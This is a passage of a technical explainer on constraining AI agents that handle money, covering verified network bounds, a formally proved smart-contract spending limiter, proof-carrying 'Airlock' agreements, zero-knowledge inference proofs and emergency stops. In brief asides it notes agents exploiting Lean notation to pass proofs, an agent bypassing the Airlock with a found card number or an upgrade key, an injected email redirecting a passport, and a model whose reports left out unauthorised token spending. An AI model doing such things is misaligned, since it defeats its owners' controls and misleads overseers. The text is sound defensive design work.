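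In larger networks, even the best lines usually leave a gap. Branch-and-bound narrows it by splitting the problem into smaller ones. For example, the verifier can cut the input range into [−1, 0], [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1]. Interval arithmetic then gives upper bounds of 1, 1.5 and 1.5, which are low enough to prove the limit. The verifier can also split on whether the input to a ReLU is positive or negative, since the ReLU is a straight line in each case.

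With 30 ReLUs whose sign is undecided, there can be up to 2³⁰ cases, or about a billion. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard, so every known exact method can take exponential time in the worst case. A verifier with a time limit may therefore return a proof, a counterexample or no answer.

### What current verifiers can handle

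α,β-CROWN came first at the July 2026 competition. It resolved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) to 138 million.

The 138-million-parameter figure is less impressive than it looks because the problems for that network concern only small changes to the pixels of particular photographs, in some cases a single pixel. Another set of problems involves checking whether a learned safety certificate, such as a control barrier function, keeps a system in its safe set. These problems cover every state that the system can be in, but their networks have only two to six inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

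None of the competition's applications is financial, and there seems to be no published proof of this kind for a network that trades or sets rates. Network size alone does not explain the gap, since one group of problems uses networks with 4,000 to 680,000 parameters. These networks predict settings for a power grid, and the verifier has to prove that the predictions do not exceed the grid's limits by more than a tolerance. A similar proof could bound how far a portfolio network can break an investor's rules.

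A plain range limit is seldom worth proving this way, because a bounded output layer already guarantees it. Verification is more useful for relationships between inputs and outputs. The owner of a rate-setting network might want to prove that higher utilisation never lowers the proposed rate when all other inputs stay the same. The competition includes such properties for networks that estimate the size of database queries and the remaining life of aircraft parts. A contract can't check such a property, because it receives only the network's actual proposal, not the one the network would have made at a different utilisation.

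Most of these proofs cover one decision at a time. Marzari and colleagues explain that a policy can pass such a check at every step and still become unsafe as small errors accumulate. To prove something about a whole sequence of actions, the verifier also needs a model of how the environment responds. Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for this problem. A proof about an agent in a market would depend, as shields do, on a market model that nobody can be sure is right.

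The verifier may also be wrong. Eight of the thirteen tools in the competition returned at least one incorrect result or left out a required counterexample. The winner did so once and the fourth-placed tool 94 times. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports flaws in both the design and the code of earlier tools that were supposed to give guarantees. The competition's organisers hope to eventually require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

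Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers, and the rounding can depend on the software that runs the network. An owner who needs a limit of 1.5 should therefore prove a slightly lower limit, such as 1.499.

### Why language models are out of reach

The competition includes a set of problems for transformers, the type of network behind language models. To make these problems tractable, the α,β-CROWN team limited the networks to two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. A language model with 70 billion parameters is about a million times larger. Transformers also use softmax, which does not become linear when a verifier fixes the sign of its input.

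A faster verifier would still need a specification. For a photograph, the region X might contain every version of it in which no pixel changes by more than a set amount. For the treasury agent, X would have to contain every invoice, email and web page that someone might write. The set Y is no easier to define. "The amount is at most 1,000 USDC" is a precise condition, but a typed tool enforces it without any proof. The owner cares whether the payment is due, which depends on facts that do not appear in the model's input.

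*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) offers a more limited guarantee by calculating bounds on the probability that a model's response to one prompt passes a fixed checking program. These bounds are certain, unlike an estimate from samples. The method explores possible responses word by word, starting with the most likely. Suppose it has confirmed acceptable responses with a total probability of 0.90 and unacceptable ones with a total of 0.02. The remaining 0.08 is unexplored, so the probability of an acceptable response lies between 0.90 and 0.98.

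Wadhwa and colleagues used the method to check models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaks of private data, insecure code and toxic language. But each result covers a single prompt, and an attacker can create a new prompt by adding a word to an invoice. The method can also estimate how often the model is risky by sampling prompts from a chosen distribution, but an attacker's prompts may come from outside that distribution. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) observes that guarantees for models of this size apply to surrounding software, distributions, tests or recorded behaviour, not to the network's worst case. The owner of a language-model agent therefore has to rely on proofs about the contract.

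### A spending limiter and its proof

Contracts are much easier to verify than networks. Their code is short, with a maximum of 24 kilobytes on Ethereum according to Bendík (2022), in *Formal Verification of Smart Contracts with The Certora Prover*, and a rule about money can be exact. The following contract holds the treasury's USDC and lets the agent pay out up to 1,000 a day:

```
day = 0
spent = 0

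pay(recipient, amount):
    require caller is the agent
    today = whole days since 1 January 1970
    if today > day:
        day = today
        spent = 0
    require spent + amount ≤ 1000
    spent = spent + amount
    transfer amount to recipient
```

If a "require" condition is false, the network cancels the whole call. Amounts cannot be negative.

An obvious invariant is spent ≤ 1000, but this describes only the contract's own counter. To reason about the money, the proof uses an extra record, paid[d], for the total that leaves the contract on day d. The contract does not store this record, which exists only for the proof. The invariant has three parts:

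1. paid[d] ≤ 1000 for every day d.
2. spent = paid[day].
3. paid[d] = 0 for every d later than day.

The owner wants the first part of the invariant, but proving it requires the other two. The proof is by induction, showing that the invariant is true at the start and that every possible call keeps it true.

- **At the start**, no money has left, so spent and every paid[d] are zero.
- **If a call fails**, the network discards its changes and the invariant stays true.
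- **If the agent pays on the stored day**, the contract skips the reset. The second "require" ensures that spent + amount is at most 1,000. Since spent and paid[day] rise by the same amount, they remain equal and neither exceeds 1,000. Later days stay at zero.
- **If the agent pays on a later day**, paid[today] is zero by part 3. The contract sets day to today and spent to zero, so part 2 is true after the reset. The rest of the argument is the same as for a payment on the stored day.

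Because `pay` is the contract's only function, these cases cover every call by every caller. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses a payment, so it applies equally to a trading network, a language model and a thief who has copied the agent's key. It assumes that the blockchain's clock never runs backwards. As with any fixed-window limit, payments can cluster around the reset, so the contract still allows 2,000 USDC to leave within minutes around midnight.

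### A faulty reset

Suppose the programmer leaves out the line "day = today". The stored day never changes, so the contract resets its counter on every call. If the stored day is 20,000 and today is day 20,001, the agent can make these payments:

| | Stored day | spent | Paid today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| After paying 1,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After paying another 1,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

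A prover that checks one call at a time would return the first payment as a counterexample. After that payment, spent is 1,000 but paid[20,000] is still zero, so part 2 of the invariant is false. The second payment exceeds the daily limit, and the agent can keep paying until the account is empty.

Throughout, spent never exceeds 1,000. If the owner had asked the prover to check only that condition, the faulty contract would have passed. One way to find such weak rules is to deliberately introduce errors into the contract and check whether any rule fails. Gambit, a tool from the smart contract verification company Certora, generates these altered copies.

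### How a prover uses formulas

Certora's main tool, the Certora Prover, takes a contract and a file of rules. According to Certora's *CLI Options*, the tool first compiles the contract into the instructions that the blockchain executes, then sends the job to Certora's servers.

Provers of this kind turn the instructions into logical formulas and add a formula stating that the rule has been broken. For a payment on the stored day, with paid short for paid[day] and paid′ for its value after the call, the formulas would be roughly:

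- spent = paid and paid ≤ 1000 (the invariant before the call)
- spent + amount ≤ 1000 (the contract's check)
- paid′ = paid + amount (the transfer)
- paid′ > 1000 (the violation)

Another program, called a solver, searches for numbers that satisfy all of them. No such numbers exist here, because paid′ equals spent + amount, which is at most 1,000. The absence of a solution proves that this kind of call cannot break the daily limit.

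If the owner left out part 2 of the invariant, the solver would find the counterexample spent = 0, paid = 1000 and amount = 1. The real contract never reaches that state, but the remaining formulas don't exclude it. A counterexample can therefore result from a missing invariant instead of a bug, and a person has to work out which.

Loops make the formulas harder to build. Suppose the contract has a function that pays a list of suppliers. If each repetition can go two ways, ten repetitions have 1,024 possible paths. *Formally Verifying Loops* (Schaffranek, 2024) describes a practical but incomplete solution in which the body of the loop is copied a fixed number of times. The Certora Prover does this, and normally warns the user if the loop could run longer. It also has an "optimistic" mode that ignores longer runs, which Certora's *Loop Unrolling* describes as unsound. If the Prover copies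 the loop three times and a mistake affects only lists of four or more payments, this mode will miss it.

Induction can cover loops of any length. OtterSec's *The Move Prover* describes a tool that, much like the proof for the limiter, checks that an invariant holds when the loop begins and that each iteration preserves it. However, someone usually has to supply the invariant, and the second part of Runtime Verification's *Formally Verifying Loops* calls this possibly the hardest task in formal verification.

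A proof about the limiter must also account for calls to other contracts, because the limiter's last line runs USDC's code. A prover can include that code, or simplify the formulas by replacing the call with an arbitrary result. But if the replacement also assumes that the call changes nothing else, the proof may miss an attack. Some tokens notify the recipient during a transfer. If the agent's address is a contract and the limiter updated its counter only after the transfer, the agent could pay itself, receive the notification and call `pay` again before the counter rose. Every repeated call would pass the check. ChainSecurity's *Aave ImmutableATokenVault Audit* assumes that the token sends no such notifications and leaves Aave's risk assessors to confirm this.

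The solver may also time out without finding a proof or a counterexample, in which case the owner should treat the rule as unproved. Certora advises that if even a trivial rule times out, the difficulty probably lies in the contract's code and not in the rule. Developers can split the code into parts or replace some calls with arbitrary results, but they then need to check that the simpler version still covers everything that matters.

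### Verification in practice

Safe provides smart accounts, which owners can use to limit an agent. Certora formally verified version 1.5.0 of Safe's account and also reviewed it by hand. Certora found several medium- and low-severity issues, and says it verified all the properties it set out to prove. However, an agent's spending limit may be in a separate module, so the owner needs to check whether any of those properties covers it.

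The public evidence is weaker for the range checks on Aave's automated engines. The proposal for these Risk Agents, as published by Goverland, reports an audit by the security firm Zellic and encourages companies such as Certora to review the final version. Certora's *Monthly Update* lists a code review of additions to the Risk Stewards, but there seems to be no published proof for the range checks themselves. An audit is a time-limited search for errors, and ChainSecurity's *Aave V4 Tokenization Spoke* warns that audits cannot uncover every vulnerability.

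In June 2023, Certora's formal proofs, which ran again whenever developers changed the code, caught a bug in Aave's governance token that let users inflate their balances, and therefore their voting power, without limit. Certora's *Security and Agility of Aave Smart Contracts via Continuous Formal Verification* (2023) adds that an attacker could reduce other users' voting power at the same time. Aave's token holders control the limits on its automated engines, so an attacker with unlimited votes could have removed all of those limits.

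Verifying a large protocol takes time and money. Certora began work on Aave V4 in March 2025, while developers were still writing it. According to Aave, the security programme, which also included manual reviews, lasted about a year and had a budget of $1.5 million. A short limiter would cost far less to verify, which is a good reason to keep the limiting code small and separate from other code.

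### True but incomplete properties

Certora (2020) reports that the Prover showed the code of an earlier version of Aave to be correct with respect to the rules that the two companies had written. But a contract can satisfy every rule and still lose money in a way that no rule covers.

Suppose a developer adds a function to the limiter that lets the agent approve other addresses to withdraw USDC. If paid[d] counts only transfers that the limiter makes, the proof still succeeds, just as a simple spending cap misses approvals. An attacker with an approval can then empty the treasury without violating the theorem, because the limiter made none of the transfers.

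A better rule would be that the limiter's USDC balance never falls by more than 1,000 in a day. This rule applies to the owner's actual loss, whichever function causes it. It is harder to prove, because the proof has to cover calls to the USDC contract as well as to the limiter.

Aave's wrongful liquidations of March 2026 are an example of an incomplete property in code that auditors had reviewed. The code enforced the step limit on the stored exchange rate, but no rule required the rate and its date to match.

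Rules can also be incomplete because they allow a contract that is too strict. A contract that rejects every payment, for example, satisfies all three parts of the limiter's invariant. The owner should therefore also use the prover to check that the agent can make an ordinary payment within the limit.

A proof may not cover the values that people enter later, either. If the limiter read its cap from a setting, and someone entered 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, the limiter would enforce the wrong cap even if its code had been proved correct. Certora's update describes a similar gap in the review of governance changes. Certora approved all 21 proposals it reviewed in that period, but BGD Labs later found that part of one was misconfigured. The two companies checked that it was safe to cancel that part.

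### What the proof assumes

The proof covers only the compiled instructions that the prover checked, so the owner should deploy exactly those instructions. Certora's *Understanding gaps between high and low level code* shows that different compiler versions can turn the same program into different instructions, and that this can change how the Certora Prover behaves. A proof about the source code would also have to assume that the compiler translated it correctly.

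The blockchain has to behave as the prover's model describes. If a block producer could set the blockchain's clock a day ahead, the agent could spend tomorrow's allowance today. The limiter would still pay out at most 1,000 for each day on that clock, but the owner could lose 2,000 in one real day.

If a limit depends on prices, the proof covers only the reported price. Suppose a version of the limiter accepts any token and requires amount × price ≤ $1,000. A prover can show that the contract enforces this rule for every price the oracle might report. But if the reported price is too low, the agent can send far more than $1,000 in real value without breaking the rule. To limit the true loss, the owner would have to assume something about the oracle, such as a maximum error of 5%, and a proof about the contract cannot establish that assumption.

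Upgrade rights can undo the guarantee. Deployed code on Ethereum is usually permanent, but many contracts keep their funds at one address and run code stored at another. Whoever controls upgrades can point the first address to new code. The induction has to cover an upgrade like any other call, and no invariant about spending is guaranteed to hold after one because the new code can do anything.

The owner can remove the upgrade function, but then nobody can repair a bug. Otherwise, a prover can show that only a particular address can upgrade the contract, and the guarantee depends on who controls that address. If the agent can obtain the key to that address, the spending limit does not bind the agent. Each new version also needs its own proof. Certora's repeated checks on Aave's code provide such proofs in principle, but a failed check protects the funds only if the people who control upgrades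 refuse to deploy that version.

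## Proofs attached to each action

The verified limiter in the previous section applies one fixed rule to every payment. Its designer must find that rule in advance and prove that everything it permits is safe. The alternative is to fix only the conditions that must stay true and make the agent prove that each action keeps them true. A small trusted program checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

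This can work because checking an argument is often much easier than finding it. Suppose a portfolio may lose at most 2.5 units in the next step. The owner assumes that token A can fall by at most 20%, token B by at most 10%, and that the two falls add up to at most 25 percentage points. The agent wants to hold 10 units of A and 6 of B. If both tokens fell by their own maximum, the loss would be 2 + 0.6 = 2.6, so a rule that adds up the separate worst cases would refuse. But the agent can submit this proof, where a and b are the two falls as fractions:

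loss = 10a + 6b = 6(a + b) + 4a ≤ 6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.20 = 2.3

The checker only has to multiply and add to check the agent's multipliers (here 6 and 4). With fifty tokens and hundreds of assumptions, the agent would need an optimisation program to find the multipliers, but the checker would still need only this arithmetic.

### From programs to single actions

The idea comes from operating systems. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed that a system publish its safety rules and run an untrusted program only if the program comes with a proof that it obeys them. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997), the host works out from the program's instructions what must be proved, and the program's author supplies the proof. Once the host has checked the proof, it can run the program any number of times without further checks. The host doesn't need to know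 who wrote the program. If someone alters the code or the proof, the check will usually fail, and if it still passes, the altered program is also safe.

Nobody can supply such a proof about a large language model, so Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, ask for a proof about each action instead. Their "contract" is a formal agreement that need not involve a blockchain, so we call it an agreement here to distinguish it from a smart contract.

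In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent, which it cannot inspect, to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The agreement contains:

- **Clauses that must hold at every instant.** The agent may commit at most 2,000 EUR, including fees. It may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.
- **Tools.** The agent can rate a hotel, book it, download mail, send the passport and claim payment.
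- **A goal.** Once all three nights are booked and the visa is granted, the agency can claim a separate 300 EUR without the family's further approval.
- **An ending.** If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the 300 EUR back.

Hotel quality can't be calculated with a formula, so when both sides sign, they choose a model and a prompt to rate hotels from photos and reviews. The system records each rating so the agent can't keep asking until it gets a better one.

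### The obligation and the check

Each tool has a model that describes every state a call might pass through, including states before the call finishes. For a booking of q EUR, the committed total either stays the same or rises by q. Let D(i, s, s′) mean that a call with input i, starting in state s, may pass through state s′. Let C(s) mean that all the clauses hold in s.

The agent sees only part of the state, known as its view. To make a call, it has to prove a statement called the obligation. In every active state s that matches the view and satisfies C,

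- at least one s′ satisfies D(i, s, s′), and
- every s′ that satisfies D(i, s, s′) also satisfies C(s′).

Without the requirement for at least one outcome, the agent could make a call that nobody had analysed, because "every outcome is safe" is automatically true when the model describes no outcomes for an input.

Every call goes through the Airlock, a program that holds the passport, the 300 EUR and the payment credentials:

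1. The Airlock reads the state and publishes the agent's view.
2. The agent chooses a call and sends it with a proof.
3. The Airlock writes out the obligation from the clauses, the tool's model and the view, and its checker tests the proof against that statement.
4. If the proof is correct, the Airlock runs that call once. Otherwise nothing runs, and the agent receives an error message.
5. The Airlock reads the state again and runs its own control routine, which keeps the clauses true between calls.

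In a sample session, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating, so the obligation is false and no proof can pass. When the agent asks for a rating, the hotel gets a 5. Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to a fake visa office, but the call fails because the address is not the consulate's. The Airlock does not have to detect the commission or the deception.

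The Airlock must write the obligation itself, because an agent that controls the wording could redefine the obligation to mean "true", and a valid proof would then establish nothing about the call. The implementation uses Lean, a language for mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. Ciliberto and colleagues cite agents that exploited changes of notation in a Lean submission system. Reservoir's *SafeVerify* describes a tool that compares submitted Lean proofs with a separate specification, partly to catch submissions that add their own unproved assumptions.

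### Which bookings the agent can prove safe

Suppose the agent has committed 900 EUR to the first night at Hotel Aurora, which has a rating of 8. A further booking of q EUR at a suitable hotel is provable exactly when 900 + q ≤ 2,000. The amount q has to cover everything the hotel may charge. With a booking fee of 3%, the results are:

| Room price | Amount with fee | New total | Can the agent prove it? |
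|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 515.00 | 1,415.00 | Yes |
| 1,060 | 1,091.80 | 1,991.80 | Yes |
| 1,080 | 1,112.40 | 2,012.40 | No |
| 1,100 | 1,133.00 | 2,033.00 | No |

The last two rooms fit the remaining 1,100 EUR only before the fee.

The 1,060 EUR room is within the budget but a bad choice, since it leaves 8.20 EUR for the third night. The Airlock would still book it, because the obligation covers only the clauses, not the goal. The agency would probably never earn its 300 EUR, but the family would have paid for two nights of a three-night trip.

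The recorded total must also limit what the hotels really charge. The Airlock therefore records each amount before it asks the payment provider to issue a payment instruction, such as a single-use card, with that limit. For every payment,

actual charges ≤ limit issued ≤ amount recorded

Adding up all the payments shows that actual spending cannot exceed the recorded total, which the clause keeps at or below 2,000 EUR. The Airlock never lowers a recorded amount, because a late charge might still arrive. If Aurora charges only 870 EUR, the agent can't spend the remaining 30 EUR of the recorded amount. In return, the limit still protects the family after the agreement ends, provided nobody can issue new payment instructions and the provider keeps respecting the old limits.

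### The theorems and their assumptions

The central theorem is that the agreement's clauses hold at every instant from its start until it closes, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits. The proof is by induction, like the one for the spending limiter. The agreement starts in a state that satisfies the clauses, and every call and control step keeps them true. This result needs the first four assumptions in the table. The other three extend it from the Airlock's records to the real world, and to every possible agent.

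| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only proofs of true statements. |
| Coverage | The tool models include every state that a real call can pass through. |
| Control | The Airlock's own routine starts the agreement only if the clauses hold, and keeps them true between calls. |
| Execution integrity | The Airlock runs only the call whose proof it accepted, and runs it before the proof expires. |
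| Fidelity | The records continue to describe the world correctly. |
| Adequacy | If the records are correct and the clauses hold, the world is safe in the sense that the parties defined. |
| Isolation | The agent can affect the protected system only through the Airlock. |

Another theorem guarantees that the agency can collect its payment only if the goal holds when settlement begins, and that if there is a deadline, the Airlock begins either settlement or termination by then. Neither theorem guarantees that the agent will achieve the goal or that a bank will complete a transfer.

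Ciliberto and colleagues wrote the definitions and proofs in Lean and published them with the code. This makes a mathematical mistake unlikely, but it cannot show that a particular payment provider respects its limits. They report no experiments, and the proofs in the sample session are only schematic. Nobody has yet shown how often an agent would find the proofs it needs, how long that would take, or how much useful work the agent would complete. They recommend that future tests measure completed tasks alongside violations and rejected calls.

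### Comparison with fixed rules

Ciliberto and colleagues compare the obligation with a cap of 600 EUR a night to show what proofs add. The cap is safe because three nights at that price cost 1,800 EUR, but it forbids paying 900 EUR for the first night and 500 EUR for each of the others, even though the total of 1,900 EUR is also within budget. They prove that the obligation is as permissive as a safe check can be, in the sense that no safe rule based on the same view and tool models can permit a call that fails it.

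An owner who only wants a spending limit, such as the nightly cap, gains nothing from proofs. An ordinary spending limiter that keeps a running total also permits 900, 500 and 500, and the proof obligation for this clause reduces to the same inequality. Proofs become useful when a condition is easy to state but hard to turn into a rule, such as a limit on the combined loss of many related positions. For some conditions, no program can decide every case, so a fixed rule must refuse some safe actions, whereas a checker can accept any action for which someone finds a proof.

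With a fixed rule, the designer does most of the hard reasoning once, before the agent starts. When proofs are required instead, the agent has to justify every call, though the designer still writes the clauses and tool models. The agent can have another model or automated tools write the proofs, because the checker accepts a correct proof from any source. Ciliberto and colleagues also propose reusable modules for common services such as payments, with facts already proved about each tool.

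The main practical unknown is how long it takes to find a proof. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a similar Lean check for financial agents and claims that it takes microseconds. However, the 5-microsecond figure comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, a language for access rules, and measures the time to evaluate a request against a rule, not the time to find a proof. A check that a trade is below a capital limit should be fast, but a proof about many hidden or changing quantities could take much longer.

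A slow search also makes the proof harder. The Airlock accepts a proof based on an earlier view only if it covers every change the control routine's model allows since then. Suppose a token's price can rise by 0.5% between readings, and the agent takes six of these intervals to finish its proof. The price may then be about 3% higher. If the agent sells the token for a guaranteed 99.5% of the old price, it could lose about 3.4% of the token's new value. If the limit on losses is 1%, the agent can't prove that this swap stays within it, although it could have if it had been fast enough.

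If the agent finds no proof in time, the call does not run, even if it is safe. The agent can try another proof or another action. Meanwhile, the Airlock's control routine can wait, take a corrective step that the designer has already proved safe, or close the agreement. Suppose an agent runs cloud computing jobs on a budget of 1,000 EUR. The jobs cost 60 EUR an hour and take half an hour to stop, so the Airlock must keep 30 EUR for the shutdown. If it checks the bill every quarter of an hour, it must keep another 15 EUR to cover the time between checks, and begin the shutdown once the bill passes 955 EUR. Likewise, a treasury's reserve for repaying a loan needs a routine that does not wait for the agent, because the agent may still be looking for a proof when liquidation begins.

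### Isolation and wrong tool models

The guarantee fails if the agent can act without going through the Airlock. Suppose the agent has committed 900 EUR through the Airlock, then finds the family's card number and spends another 1,500 EUR directly. Real spending is 2,400 EUR, but the Airlock has recorded only 900, so the agent can produce a valid proof for another booking.

Restricting the agent's access is more practical than adding every payment it might make with the card to the tool models. Some of those payments break the budget, so if the models included them, the agent could no longer prove any call safe. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest running the agent in a container or a small virtual machine, with no access to the Airlock's files, memory or credentials. The agent should also have no network connection, except to the company that runs its language model if the agreement permits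 it. That company then sees everything the agent sends to the model. Any other service that forwards requests, like the one OpenAI's agents used in July 2026, would break the isolation.

Isolation also lets the designer study each tool without the agent, and the results apply to any agent that uses the tool. Some direct access is acceptable if the models cover everything the agent could do with it.

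Even perfect isolation does not help if a tool model is wrong. Suppose hotels add a 5% city tax to the agreed amount, but in the tool model, the charge never exceeds that amount. The agent books one room for 900 EUR and another for 1,100 EUR, with a valid proof each time. The hotels charge 945 and 1,155 EUR, and the total of 2,100 EUR exceeds the family's 2,000 EUR budget. The checker worked correctly, but the coverage and fidelity assumptions were false. If the Airlock had recorded the tax, only 1,055 EUR would have been left after the first booking, and the largest safe second booking would have been about 1,004 EUR before tax.

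A model can also be too cautious. If it allows for fees of any size, the agent can't prove that any booking stays within the budget. Tools that call smart contracts may be easier to model because the code is often public, but the models still have to cover other people's transactions.

The agreement itself may omit something important. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of an agreement that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. They suggest using AI systems to search for such bad outcomes before the parties sign. They also warn that a hotel could write its description to win a high rating, and that an agreement can serve both parties while harming other people. They prove their theorems for one agent under one agreement and leave the case of several agents sharing resources to a later paper.

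Translating rules from ordinary language creates similar gaps. Rashie's system uses an AI model to translate a firm's written rules into Lean, and Rashie identifies this step as the main point of attack. One sample rule forbids trades that exceed 10% of the firm's available daily capital. If the translation applies the limit to each trade separately, ten trades can use 65% of the capital, even if each is limited to 10% of what remains. Lean will accept either this version or one that limits the day's total, because it has no way to check which the firm meant.

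### Proving which model ran

Another kind of proof concerns the origin of a recommendation instead of its effects. A zero-knowledge proof of inference shows that a particular model turned a particular input into a particular output, without revealing the model's weights (its learned parameters). It works as follows:

1. The model's owner publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them.
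2. The owner runs the model and generates a proof that the committed weights produce this output from this input.
3. Anyone can check the proof against the commitment, without running the model.

Generating the proof takes a lot of computation because the proof has to cover the whole calculation. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of the network separately and links the layers with fingerprints of the values that pass between them, which lets many machines work at once. The verifier also compares the commitment with the announced model.

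Published overheads vary widely. *DiFR* (2025) collects earlier figures, including some for a system called zkLLM. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives results for zkLLM on a smaller model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports some of the newest timings, although its purpose is to prove claims about training. The tests differ in how much work they cover, so the rows are not directly comparable.

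| System | Parameters | Time to generate the proof | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose compiler | 7 billion | 2,646 seconds per token | *DiFR* |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds per run of the network, plus 986 for the commitment | *DiFR* |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| zkLLMPoT | 0.125 to 13 billion | 16 to 131 seconds for 512 tokens | *zkLLMPoT* |

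At 803 seconds per token, a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days to prove if each token needed a separate proof. The zkLLMPoT figures suggest that proving a whole passage together is much faster, but even a proof that takes a minute or two is too slow for most trades.

Checking is faster, taking 2.36 seconds for the 183 kB zkLLM proof for the 7-billion-parameter model. That is convenient for a person but demanding for a smart contract, because every computer that verifies the ledger would have to repeat the check. The lighter method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the calculation and 12 milliseconds to check. But it sends about 3.4 MB of data, reveals some of the weights, and examines only selected paths through the network.

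Hardware attestation relies on the computer's processor instead of these proofs. The processor measures the software it loads into a protected area and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. Another party can then compare this measurement with the one for the program it expects. AMD's SEV-SNP does this for virtual machines, and the Airlock's design uses attestation to let both parties confirm which version is running. They have to trust the manufacturer and the processor's security, and they still have to review the program.

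Zero-knowledge proofs depend on correct software too. Zero-knowledge virtual machines can prove that almost any program ran correctly. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* warns that a bug in a single step of the underlying method can silently invalidate every proof such a machine produces.

### When evidence about the model helps

Neither zero-knowledge proofs nor attestation can show that a recommendation is safe. If the treasury agent proposes a payment based on a false invoice, a valid proof will still confirm that the approved model made the proposal.

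Such evidence is useful when people have reviewed a particular model and want a smart contract to accept recommendations only from that model. Someone who steals the publishing key for a lending pool's engine can then submit only values that the reviewed model produced, instead of any value within the permitted range. This would have addressed LlamaRisk's complaint that outsiders could not verify what code ran in Aave's engine. A pool that changes a rate every eight hours can wait several minutes for a proof. If the model is a short formula or a small network, the proof should take far less computation than the ones in the table.

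The smart contract must also check the model's inputs. An operator who can invent the utilisation figure can make even a correctly run model recommend almost any rate, so the contract should compare that figure with its own records. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an operator could run the model repeatedly and submit only the answer they prefer unless the contract fixes the random numbers in advance. The contract still can't force the operator to submit a recommendation they dislike.

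The contract also needs to limit the effects of each recommendation. The update that caused Aave's wrongful liquidations in March 2026 would probably have come with a valid proof of computation, because the engine appears to have calculated it as designed.

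## Delays, human approval and emergency stops

Some harmful actions will pass every limit described so far, because someone set a cap too high, overlooked a way to move money out of the account or trusted a wrong price. The total harm then depends on how long the agent continues before someone stops it.

### How much an agent can lose before a stop

Let r be the largest loss per hour that the other limits permit. Let t₁ be the time until someone notices a problem, t₂ the further time until a stop takes effect, and K any loss that the stop cannot prevent. Then

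loss ≤ r × (t₁ + t₂) + K

Suppose the treasury agent can lose at most 40 USDC an hour. The owner notices a problem after ten hours and takes two more to revoke the agent's key, so the agent can lose 40 × 12 = 480 USDC. If the agent has also bought 2,000 USDC worth of a token that might fall by 20% before the owner can sell it, K is 400 and the limit on the total loss is 880 USDC. K also covers token approvals that other addresses can still use and signed payments that nobody has submitted yet.

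The multiplication works only if losses cannot all occur within a short time. A cap of 960 USDC a day has the same average rate, but the agent can spend all 960 in the first minute, and a stop twelve hours later then saves none of that day's allowance.

Noticing a problem is often the longest part of the delay. OpenAI took 91 days to discover that its research model had spent another wallet's test tokens. If the treasury's owner took as long, the agent, at 40 USDC an hour, could lose 87,360 USDC. The research model's own reports left out the spending, and other agents' reports can do the same, so an owner should base alerts on the ledger.

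### Limits before an order reaches an exchange

Automated traders can lose money much faster than a person can respond, so regulators require brokers and trading firms to check orders before sending them. In the United States, the SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2010, covers brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange, whether for themselves or for customers. Their controls must be reasonably designed to reject:

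- orders that would take a customer or the broker above a pre-set credit or capital threshold;
- orders whose price or size is outside set ranges, singly or over a short period;
- orders that look like duplicates.

The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these financial checks, so a customer who runs a trading agent can't loosen them. The broker's surveillance staff must also receive immediate reports of completed trades, and its chief executive must certify the controls every year. But the broker chooses the thresholds, and the controls need only be "reasonably designed", which is a weaker standard than a guarantee that no such order gets through.

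The main EU requirements are in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, usually called RTS 6. A firm that trades by algorithm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses, an ability the regulation calls "kill functionality". Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades, and an algorithm that is still running could send new orders straight afterwards. The firm must therefore also be able to shut the algorithm down without disrupting the market.

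The text the European Commission adopted in 2016 also requires automatic limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. An order counts towards these limits as soon as the firm sends it. Another control disables a trading strategy after it has run a set number of times, until a designated employee turns it back on. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event.

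RTS 6 allows a firm to submit an order that the firm's own checks have blocked, but only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances. The risk department must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a software failure at the American broker Knight Capital led to a loss of more than $460 million. Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. It neither admitted nor denied the findings about the failure in the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), and agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

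Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter originally stopped Power Peg once the smaller orders had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved this counter to another part of the program, so Power Peg would no longer stop when the order was filled. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change.

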